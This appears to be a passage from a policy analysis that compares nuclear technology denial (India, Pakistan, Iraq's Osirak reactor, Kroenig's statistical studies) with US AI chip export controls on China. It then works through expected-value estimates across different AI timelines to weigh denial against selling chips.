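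India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Canada then ended its nuclear assistance, and the main exporting countries tightened their export rules. These controls came too late to delay the first test, and India waited 24 years to test again more for political than technical reasons.

The effect is easier to see in power stations. Canada had been helping India build two reactors of the same design in Rajasthan. The first supplied electricity seven years and four months after construction began. On the same timetable the second would have done so in August 1975, but it took until November 1980. This is the best comparison of the four, because the country, site and design are the same. Even so, Indian builders should have been faster the second time, and some of the delay may have been unrelated to Canada.

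Pakistan began its nuclear programme in 1972. Kroenig dates French help with a plutonium extraction plant to 1974, but France withdrew in 1978 under American pressure. By then the engineer A. Q. Khan had brought home centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and Pakistani buyers were ordering parts from companies across Europe. China supplied enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a bomb design between 1981 and 1986. Kroenig dates Pakistan's first assembled weapon to 1990.

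If Pakistan had taken eight years from its first French help to build a bomb, as Israel did, it would have had one in 1982. But the French plant in Pakistan would have been under international inspection, unlike the one in Israel, so it might never have produced plutonium for a bomb. Pakistan also shows that leakage matters, since the delay would probably have been longer without its foreign purchases.

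| Country | Milestone | Expected with continued help | Actual | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | First test | Early 1951 | October 1952 | Under 2 years |
| China | First test | Early 1963 | October 1964 | Under 2 years |
| India | Second Rajasthan reactor | August 1975 | November 1980 | About 5 years |
| Pakistan | First weapon | 1982 | 1990 | Up to 8 years, possibly none |

None of the four programmes clearly reached its milestone sooner because it lost help. All four did reach it, though, and historians write less about programmes that collapsed after losing a supplier.

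### Statistical studies of nuclear assistance

Studying every country avoids that selection bias. Kroenig collected yearly data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 and recorded which received "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with bomb design, large amounts of weapons-grade material, or help building plants to make it. Three of the 12 recipients acquired nuclear weapons by 2000, compared with six of the other 144 countries.

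To allow for other differences, Kroenig used a proportional-hazards model, which medical researchers use to study how treatments affect survival. It estimates the chance that something happens in a given year if it hasn't happened yet:

Yearly risk = baseline risk × e^(*b*₁ × assistance + *b*₂ × industry + …)

Assistance is 1 for countries that have received it and 0 for others. Kroenig estimated *b*₁ at 2.093. Since e^2.093 is about 8.1, assistance multiplied a country's yearly risk of getting the bomb by about 8.1. A country with a 1% chance each year without help would have about a 10% chance over ten years. With help, its yearly chance would be 8.1% and its ten-year chance about 57%.

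The effect was smaller among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, where assistance multiplied the risk by 4.4. That figure is more relevant to a determined rival because it excludes countries that never wanted a bomb. It is also very imprecise because there are so few cases, and its standard error implies a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 17.

A more serious problem is that suppliers choose whom to help. Kroenig had earlier found that states tend to help countries that share an enemy with them. Such countries may want a bomb more than others do, whether or not they get help. Kroenig therefore compared recipients with non-recipients that had similar incomes, industry, rivalries and alliances, and the estimated effect rose to more than 13 times. But matching can't adjust for unmeasured differences, such as a leader's determination.

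The results also depend on judgements about what counts as help. Wellerstein points out that Kroenig does not count Britain's part in the Manhattan Project. Kroenig counts Pakistan as a recipient from 1974 because of a plant that France never finished. He describes Egypt as a country that sought help for decades and was rebuffed, but lists it as receiving French help from 1980. The main finding did hold when Kroenig removed China, Israel or Pakistan from the data one at a time.

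In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries receiving peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors raised the risk. Kroenig, whose definition excludes such help, was one of four scholars who responded to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (2010). Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow later found a higher risk of weapons programmes among countries that received technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on making and processing nuclear fuel. The IAEA both promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites.

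Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finds that countries with nuclear power were not significantly more likely to seek bombs. This counts against the view that civilian help leads to bombs. Twenty-eight countries built or inherited power reactors and never pursued a bomb. Of the 17 that pursued one after 1954, only five had a nuclear energy programme first, and only Argentina already had a reactor running.

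Miller accepts that nuclear power gives a country useful skills, but argues that it also exposes the country to inspectors and spies and makes it dependent on foreign fuel. In the 1970s the United States wholly or partly blocked exports of enrichment or plutonium technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or secured stricter safeguards on them. Only Pakistan went on to build a bomb. *Supply to Deny* likewise argues that research on the dangers of nuclear assistance overlooks how suppliers have used that assistance to prevent proliferation. These arguments favour conditional supply over a complete cut-off, because a supplier must be selling something before it can threaten to withdraw it.

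Statistics on nuclear assistance don't directly measure the effect of denial, because they compare countries that received help with countries that didn't, many of which never asked for it. Still, a fairly consistent finding that denial makes countries more likely to acquire nuclear weapons would be hard to reconcile with Kroenig's results.

### Domestic engineers and bad management

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move outwards, separating them from the uranium-235. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that most countries can now build simple centrifuges themselves. The wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge employed 12,000 people and covered 44 acres under one roof. Kemp writes that by the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. The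 plant would have fitted in a school cafeteria and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

Kemp bases this argument on the history of centrifuges in twenty countries. Fourteen succeeded with very modest resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). MIT News' *3 Questions* adds that today's controls would not have stopped past programmes. If Kemp is right, the few countries that have the bomb are mostly those that wanted it, and export controls deserve less credit than Dalton suggests.

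The obvious objection to Kemp's account is that Pakistan and Iraq went to great trouble to buy foreign centrifuge technology that, by that account, they could have developed themselves. Buying may have been faster, in which case denial still caused delay. Domestic ability also varies a great deal, so a centrifuge that is easy for Sweden to build may not be easy for Libya. In Kroenig's data, countries above a threshold of steel and electricity production were about 31 times as likely to get the bomb in a given year as those below it, a much larger difference than assistance made.

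Jacques Hymans's 2012 book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* offers a different explanation for slow programmes. Successful programmes that began before 1970 took about seven years on average, while later ones took about seventeen. Hymans blames political leaders who interfered with their scientists, demanded quick results and promoted loyal followers.

Export controls also tightened in the 1970s, and the countries that started later were mostly poorer, so the dates alone can't show which explanation is right. Iraq is a better test because it obtained a great deal of foreign equipment, yet from 1981 to 1991 it tried centrifuges, chemical enrichment, lasers and other methods without producing enough material for a bomb. Like the Soviet memory factory in Yerevan, Iraq's programme suggests that bad management can waste technology that leaks through controls.

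Hymans (2011) argues that civilian nuclear cooperation can weaken a country's ability to build weapons, because scientists with foreign training and contacts find it easier to emigrate or pursue their own research. If this is common, refusing to train a rival's scientists could keep them at home and available to its weapons programme. Restrictions on Chinese AI researchers could have a similar effect, since many of them would otherwise work in American labs.

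### Israel's strike on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Ten years later Iraq still had no bomb. Supporters of the strike say the delay it caused was decisive, and former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak put it at up to 15 years. Critics say the strike led Iraq to start the weapons programme that Israel had feared.

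#### The case for delay

*Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) disputes the claim that the strike on Osirak delayed Iraq's nuclear program, but credits Jeremy Tamsett with the most careful case for it. Osirak could have produced plutonium. After the reactor was destroyed, Iraq had to turn to enriching uranium, which was harder and took money and engineers from any attempt to build another reactor. France declined to rebuild Osirak, and Iraq abandoned its design for a secret replacement in 1988. A CIA assessment, *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), also called the strike a significant setback, but said it probably did not change Iraq's long-term ambitions.

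Much depends on how quickly Osirak would have made plutonium. A bomb needs at least 5 kilograms of it, and Reiter collects estimates of the production rate that differ by a factor of 25.

| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |
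| Tamsett | 25 kg | Under 3 months |

The Congressional Research Service gave the most cautious estimate, that Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to get enough material for a bomb. All the estimates assume that Iraq could evade inspections.

#### The case for acceleration

Reiter argues that Iraq could not have secretly made plutonium for a bomb at the Osirak reactor. Making enough for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, in front of French technicians and probably cameras. It would also have used extra fuel, and France could have stopped deliveries. However, Iraq had agreed to admit the technicians only until 1989, which weakens the argument.

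After the strike, Saddam Hussein brought back the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, to work on a secret programme and eventually run it. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected it to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994, and the former inspector David Albright estimated that it would have enough for two by 1995.

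The large growth in staff shows only that Iraq increased its effort, and the strike was not the only possible cause. Iraq had been at war with Iran since September 1980, which gave Saddam another reason to want a bomb. In August 1981 the US State Department judged that the strike had set the programme back temporarily but might have "heightened Iraq's interest" in nuclear weapons, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021).

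Reiter also argues that Iraq would not have had a bomb by 1991 even without the strike, because its scientists had not solved several weapon design problems. If so, the strike did not save the coalition from facing a nuclear-armed Iraq in the Gulf War. This argument covers only 1991, and the strike could have had quite a different effect on whether Iraq had a bomb by the mid-1990s.

#### Braut-Hegghammer's findings

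*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the strike set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Despite "gross inefficiencies", Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability a decade later.

In a policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer adds that Iraq meant Osirak to train its scientists, not to produce plutonium for bombs. They would need those skills if Iraq later obtained a better reactor free of inspections. This weakens Barak's claim, because Iraq was further from a bomb in 1981 than Israel feared. But it also partly supports the strike, which destroyed a training centre for a future programme.

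Whether the strike delayed or accelerated an Iraqi bomb therefore depends on when Iraq would otherwise have started a secret programme and how long the work would have taken. Suppose that Iraq would have had a bomb in 1993 after the strike, which is Jafar's earlier date, and that without the strike it would have started in 1983. If the work had taken 12 years, as it would have after 1981, the bomb would have come in 1995, and the strike accelerated it by two years. If skills learned at Osirak had cut the work to eight years, the bomb would have come in 1991, and the strike delayed it by two years.

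Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor seems more likely to have sped up Iraq's nuclear weapons programme than to have slowed it, because Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer agree that it turned a slow, closely watched effort into a large secret one. The size of the effect is unknown because the Gulf War ended the programme before it produced a bomb.

Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of such attacks depends on the target's progress. A country at an early stage may decide that rebuilding costs too much, while one that has mastered the technology may rush to build a bomb. Syria fits the first part, since it does not seem to have replaced the suspected reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Iraq fits less well, because it was also at an early stage but expanded its programme. On this theory, China would be more likely than Iraq was to respond to denial by accelerating, since it already has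 a large chip industry. But refusing to sell a country chips does not make it fear attack the way bombing it does.

### What the Iraqi records changed

For twenty years the debate was mostly about the Osirak reactor itself, because outsiders could calculate how much plutonium it might make but knew little about what Saddam had decided or how Iraq responded to the strike. In 1983, two years after the strike, the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme and thought an Iraqi bomb would depend on a foreign reactor, but Iraq had already begun a covert programme to enrich uranium.

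Memoirs and defectors' accounts filled some gaps but contradicted each other. The physicist Khidhir Hamza wrote that Saddam had ordered a bomb in December 1979, while another physicist, Imad Khadduri, said the weapons programme began only after the June 1981 strike. Hamza's critics included Saddam's son-in-law, who called him a professional liar. American forces captured Iraqi government files after the 2003 invasion, and Braut-Hegghammer drew on previously unavailable materials, as The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* notes. Historians could then examine what the reactor was for and whether an organised weapons programme had existed before the strike.

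The equivalent for AI would be internal Chinese documents, especially ones that officials and companies wrote before they knew about a control.

| Record | Question it could help answer |
|---|---|
| Labs' chip orders and training plans from before October 2022 | How much compute did they expect to have? |
| Huawei's and SMIC's development schedules from before May 2019 | How soon would they have built substitutes anyway? |
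| Chip-fund budget papers from before and after each rule | Did officials spend more because of the controls? |
| Logs of training runs | Which chips did the labs use, and how much did they distil? |

Some of these records could become public early through smuggling trials, stock-market filings or leaks. The rest may stay closed for decades, and Iraq's records became available only because an army seized them.

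Even secret papers can be unreliable. A Chinese official who wants money for a chip factory has an incentive to blame American controls, whether or not they prompted the project. Plans can also be too optimistic, so a lab's pre-2022 schedule may overstate what it would have achieved with unlimited chips. Researchers could correct for this by checking how often the same lab met its earlier targets.

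### A threshold and a race

Once a country has built its first bomb, it can threaten terrible damage, and a rival that built one two years earlier loses most of the advantage of having been first. Studies of nuclear denial therefore concentrate on when a country gets its first bomb. Kemp writes that the technologies needed to make nuclear weapons "have remained static" while countries' own abilities have grown, so almost any delay eventually ends.

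AI has no single threshold of this kind. Its frontier keeps moving, as the frontier in computing did during the Cold War, so a two-year delay matters again with each new generation of models.

Scale also matters more for AI than for nuclear weapons. A few bombs may be enough to deter an attack, but the economic and military value of an AI model depends partly on how many copies a country can run. The invented numbers below show how denial might affect a rival's first model able to do a skilled engineer's job.

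| | Without denial | With denial |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the model | January 2028 | May 2028 |
| Copies the rival can run a year later | 10 million | 2 million |

A study modelled on nuclear history would record a four-month delay but miss that the rival had lost 80% of the engineering work its models could do. It could also overstate how much denial slowed the rival if denial delayed the model by a year but led the rival to build enough chip factories to eventually run 20 million copies of it.

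## Using an uncertain estimate to choose a strategy

Governments have to choose their controls before anyone knows whether or when those controls will backfire. The choice also depends on when AI will become so powerful that a country's position at that moment matters far more than its position earlier or later. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* describes the dispute as one about this timing. If such AI arrives within two or three years, controls could give the United States an important advantage. If it takes a decade or more, China will probably have built its own chip industry by then, and the controls will have sped up its development.

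### The chance that denial helps when it matters

Denial helps at the decisive moment if that moment comes before the crossover date. Both dates are uncertain, so the calculation uses probabilities for a series of periods:

Chance that denial helps = sum over all periods of (chance that decisive AI arrives in the period × chance that the crossover is still to come)

The relevant crossover date is the one for a government's current choice between keeping tight controls and loosening them. What Chinese firms have already built in response to past controls will exist under either policy, so it isn't a reason to choose either one.

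| Period | Crossover happens | Crossover still to come at mid-period | Decisive AI, short timelines | Decisive AI, long timelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2% | 99% | 50% | 0% |
| 2028–30 | 8% | 94% | 30% | 5% |
| 2031–35 | 30% | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| 2036–40 | 20% | 50% | 5% | 30% |
| 2041–50 | 10% | 35% | 5% | 50% |
| Never | 30% | | | |

The crossover probabilities are invented, because nobody has estimated them. They are low before 2031 because, in Rhodium Group's scenarios, strict enforcement backfires by 2030 only if Chinese chip production exceeds the optimistic case.

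*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The table uses the midpoint of that range as the first figure in the short-timelines column. The other figures in that column are assumptions. The long-timelines column describes someone who expects decisive AI to take about a decade or more.

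With short timelines, the chance that denial helps is

0.50 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 89%

The same sum with long timelines gives 48%.

The decision also depends on the size of the possible gains and losses. Suppose denial leaves the rival 6 months further behind if decisive AI arrives before the crossover, and 12 months further ahead if it arrives afterwards. Denial then lengthens the lead by about 4 months on average with short timelines, and shortens it by about 3 months with long ones. Two people who agree about how China will respond to denial can therefore both be right, given their beliefs about timelines, to recommend opposite policies.

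In general, denial is worth choosing if the chance that it helps is greater than

(loss if it backfires + other costs) / (gain if it helps + loss if it backfires)

With no other costs, the threshold in this example is 12 / 18, or 67%.

### How far to trust the timelines

The exact forecast for 2027 hardly affects the choice of strategy. If the chance of decisive AI in 2027 is 35% or 65% instead of 50%, with the difference moved to or from 2028–30, the chance that denial helps stays between 89% and 90%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks an AI that can take over AI research has a less than even chance of arriving in 2027 but, barring a slowdown, would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. That disagreement with Lifland and colleagues wouldn't change the policy, though a disagreement over whether decisive AI arrives in 2029 or 2039 could.

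These forecasts can change a lot within months. Less than three months before the November update, even its most bullish forecaster gave only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The forecasters then moved their dates earlier, mainly because the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much.

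A slowdown would weaken the case for denial somewhat, because it would give China more time to develop substitutes. If it delayed every arrival in the short-timelines column by one period, the chance that denial helps would fall from 89% to 78%.

The calculation also treats the two dates as independent, which they probably aren't. If AI advances quickly, it may help Chinese engineers design chips and machines sooner. An early decisive date would then tend to come with an early crossover, which would make 89% too high.

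There may also be no single decisive moment. In *The Race to What?*, a critique of the case for a US lead, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead should cover, how large it should be and how long it should last. If AI's effects build up gradually, the same formula works, but the timeline columns should give the share of AI's total importance that falls in each period.

### The case for protecting the compute lead

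Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States has limited time to secure its advantage. The company thinks the United States may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028 if it tightens chip controls and stops large-scale distillation. More compute lets a lab run more experiments and find better algorithms, so a lead in chips would grow into a lasting lead in models.

Anthropic also connects the lead to safety, because when two countries are nearly level, companies feel pressure to release models without enough testing and governments hesitate to regulate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. He proposes that American companies slow down together without giving up the country's lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier,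 Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) combines "holding the line on export controls" and safety talks with China.

The size of the lead limits how long American labs could slow down alone. If Chinese labs are four months behind and keep advancing at the frontier's recent pace, a complete stop in the United States would erase the lead in four months. Anthropic is delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. If a similar delay set every leading American lab back six weeks, the labs would lose about a third of a four-month lead.

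This case depends on the claim that extra compute produces a lasting lead in models and that Chinese substitutes will arrive too late to matter. Anthropic says there is "little evidence" that China's drive for self-reliance will challenge American and allied leadership in advanced computing. The small gap between American and Chinese models is the most obvious evidence against the claim, but Anthropic attributes it to Chinese talent, loopholes and distillation. If that is right, the gap should widen once the United States closes the loopholes.

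Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policy. It competes with Chinese open models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in remarks reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). It is also now publicly traded, and investors will value it more highly if its rivals have fewer chips. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was leading the AI race when its chief executive proposed slowing the race.

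### The case for selling American chips

*Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), the Nvidia chief executive's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, says that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. Huang added that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Rhodium Group describes Huang and his allies as doubting that self-improving AI would break sharply from earlier progress. They argue that tighter controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American computing.

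Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), emphasises the loss of influence. Chinese developers used to write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Now many design their products for Chinese chips, and their spending helps fund competing systems, especially Huawei's.

This policy would slow China only if Chinese companies were willing to return to American chips and those purchases held back Chinese chipmakers by more than the chips sped up Chinese AI. The second condition is hard to meet. IFP estimated that with a full ban and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026, and that approving sales of Nvidia's B30A chip would cut this to less than 4 times. Smuggling makes the actual difference between a ban and approved sales smaller, but the immediate benefit to Chinese labs would still be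 large, while any harm to Huawei would take years to build up.

Nvidia would earn more if it could sell freely to China, and ITIF's supporters include corporations. Nvidia also has a reason to stress its compliance with the rules, because Congress is investigating how its chips reach China. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang conceded at the hearing that people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips.

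The Chinese government has an interest in persuading Washington that controls are useless. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who say American pressure could speed the move to domestic chips. They may be right, but they would have reason to say so even if the controls were working well.

### Costs to American research

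The best-known estimates of the cost to American innovation seem to disagree. In CSIS's study of thirty chip companies, R&D spending rose between the two years before the October 2022 controls and the two years after, by 68% at companies affected by the controls and by 27% at the others. ITIF calculates that a complete break with China would reduce American chipmakers' annual revenue by $77 billion and their R&D spending by about $14 billion, from $56 billion.

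ITIF calculated its figure of about $14 billion by multiplying $77 billion in revenue by 17.7%, the share of revenue that American chip companies spend on R&D. The calculation assumes a ban on all chip sales to China, which goes much further than the real controls. In ITIF's milder case, restrictions on listed companies cost American firms 10% of their revenue from China, and R&D falls by only about $1 billion.

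CSIS measured companies' actual R&D spending, but its comparison doesn't show that the controls were harmless. It classified companies as affected based on what their managers told investors, and many of those companies sold products for AI data centres just as demand surged. Without the controls, their R&D spending might have risen by 80% instead of 68%. CSIS names the AI boom and government subsidies as possible explanations for the increase.

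The two studies are therefore fairly consistent. Controls on a narrow range of AI chips seem to have done little visible damage to American research during a boom, while a complete break could do much more, especially if demand elsewhere were weak. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* argues that Washington's erratic deal-making also does harm by making it harder for companies to plan their R&D.

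ITIF's model also gives less support than one might expect to the idea that lost American sales finance Chinese rivals. Of the $77 billion in lost sales, only about $9 billion would go to Chinese chipmakers, and most of the rest would go to companies in South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and Japan. But the model divides the lost sales according to each country's share of the world market in 2022, and Chinese buyers under political pressure would probably favour Chinese suppliers more than those shares imply.

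### China's willingness to cooperate

If slowing AI down safely eventually requires an agreement with China, the choice of strategy depends partly on how denial affects the chance of reaching one. Anthropic expects talks to go best when the United States has a large lead. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that the US was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", and that Chinese researchers objected that he wanted cooperation and containment at once.

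*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, but that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Under that strategy, denial is useful because Washington can offer to end it, which it can't do if it wants a permanent lead.

In the earlier example, suppose an agreement would be worth 12 months of lead. If denial lowers the chance of an agreement from 30% to 20%, the expected loss equals 1.2 months of lead, and the threshold for choosing denial rises from 67% to 73%. If denial raises the chance to 40%, as it might if Anthropic's argument is right, the threshold falls to 60%. Either change would leave the choice the same for people with the short or long timelines in the table, but could reverse it for someone whose timeline falls in between.

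Some cooperation is possible while controls are in force. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline would require much less of either government than a limit on AI development would.

### Choices that are hard to reverse

A natural compromise is to deny China chips for the next few years, then relax the controls if decisive AI hasn't arrived. Mowshowitz argues that a good plan should work whether or not the crucial events happen in 2027, and this plan appears to meet that standard.

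Induced innovation can outlast the controls that caused it. Chinese factories, software and trained engineers won't disappear if Washington lifts the controls, and Beijing may keep protecting them, as it did when it discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips.

Suppose relaxing the controls later would halve the 12-month loss from backfire without reducing the earlier gain. With long timelines, denial would then roughly break even instead of producing a net loss of 3 months. If the controls were relaxed too late to recover any of the backfire loss, the net loss would be no smaller.

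Selling is hard to reverse too. A chip sold in 2027 will still be training models several years later, even if the rules have changed by then. Computing power rented from an American company is easier to take away, because the company can close the account. But the customer keeps any model it has already trained.

### Different timing for chips, machines and rented computing

A new rule can also come too late to help. If it doesn't reduce a rival's computing power until 2028 and decisive AI arrives in 2027, the rule won't affect the outcome, however distant its crossover date. Each kind of control therefore slows the rival only for a limited period.

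Rules on rented computing have the fastest effect, followed by rules on chip sales and then rules on chipmaking equipment. The time China needs to find substitutes probably increases in the same order. Chinese companies can start replacing rented capacity with data centres at home fairly soon, but they will need the most time to replace chipmaking equipment.

Evidence on chip output suggests that the crossover would come late for chips too. CFR estimates that even if Huawei increased its AI chip production a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia. This estimate compares two companies, not China with and without controls, but it shows how much Huawei would have to grow to replace large imports from Nvidia.

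The next table applies the earlier timelines to new controls with invented windows. A control is "too late" if decisive AI arrives before the control has any effect.

| New control | Slows the rival during | Short timelines: too late / helps / backfires | Long timelines: too late / helps / backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented computing | 2027–30 | 0% / 80% / 20% | 0% / 5% / 95% |
| Chips | 2028–35 | 50% / 40% / 10% | 0% / 20% / 80% |
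| Chipmaking equipment | 2031–40 | 80% / 15% / 5% | 5% / 45% / 50% |

Someone with short timelines should focus on rented computing, and a new equipment rule would probably make little difference to them. Someone with long timelines should be most willing to restrict equipment and least willing to restrict rental, and could reasonably support selling China computing time while refusing to sell it chipmaking equipment.

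The windows matter as much as the timelines. If restricting rental doesn't lead Chinese firms to build much more than they otherwise would, its crossover may never come, and in that case the 95% chance of backfire no longer applies. Existing controls also differ from new ones because they have already had years to take effect.

### What more information is worth

Information is valuable to a policymaker only if it could change the decision. Suppose a policymaker thinks tight controls are equally likely to lengthen the lead by 4 months or shorten it by 3. On average they add half a month, so the policymaker should keep them. Someone who knew the true effect would keep the controls in the first case and relax them in the second, for an average gain of 2 months. Perfect information would add 1.5 months to the average lead compared with deciding without it.

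Real studies are less reliable. If a study is right 80% of the time and finds that the controls help, keeping them is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 2.6 months. If it finds that they backfire, the policymaker relaxes them and gets zero. Each result is equally likely, so the average is 1.3 months, and the study is worth 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8 months.

The same study has no value for a policymaker who starts out 90% sure that the controls help. Even if the study found that the controls backfire, the policymaker should still think there is a 69% chance that they help, and should keep them. Governments should therefore ask which result would lead them to act differently before they pay for research.

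| Finding | Policy it would favour | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| China makes advanced chips in volume with its own EUV machines | Looser equipment controls, since they would have little left to protect | Take apart chips on sale and track orders for machine parts |
| Chinese labs fall further behind after losing rented computing | Keeping the rental rule | Compare labs that lost different amounts of computing |
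| Chinese firms buy approved American chips and order fewer from Huawei | More chip sales | Approve a limited sale and follow both sets of orders |
| AI research speeds up much less than the November forecasts imply | Equipment controls over rental controls | Repeat METR's estimate at several labs |

Some of this monitoring is cheap. CSIS recommends that governments regularly analyse the economic effects of their export controls and build their own knowledge of the market instead of depending on companies. Huang says Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. Better data on where chips end up would help researchers separate the effects of denial from those of leakage.

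Staggered rules would provide stronger evidence but give up more of any slowing effect. BIS could apply a new limit on rented computing to some Chinese companies six months before others, choosing the order by lottery. If a full rule would set China back by 4 months a year, and the delay covered a quarter of the computing involved, the test would give up about half a month of slowing (4 × ½ × ¼). That is less than the 0.8 months that a fairly reliable study was worth in the example.

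The lottery would have to select companies rather than countries. If BIS restricted Malaysia before Indonesia, Chinese labs could rent in Indonesia instead, and the test would mostly measure how easily they moved. Even a lottery among companies would miss any effect common to both groups, such as faster growth at Huawei, so BIS would still have to track Chinese chip production separately.

The results would also have to arrive in time. Waiting for each lab's next major model could take more than a year, which is too long for anyone who expects decisive AI in 2027. The size of new training runs and the price of computing inside China would change sooner, though they are less direct measures of progress.
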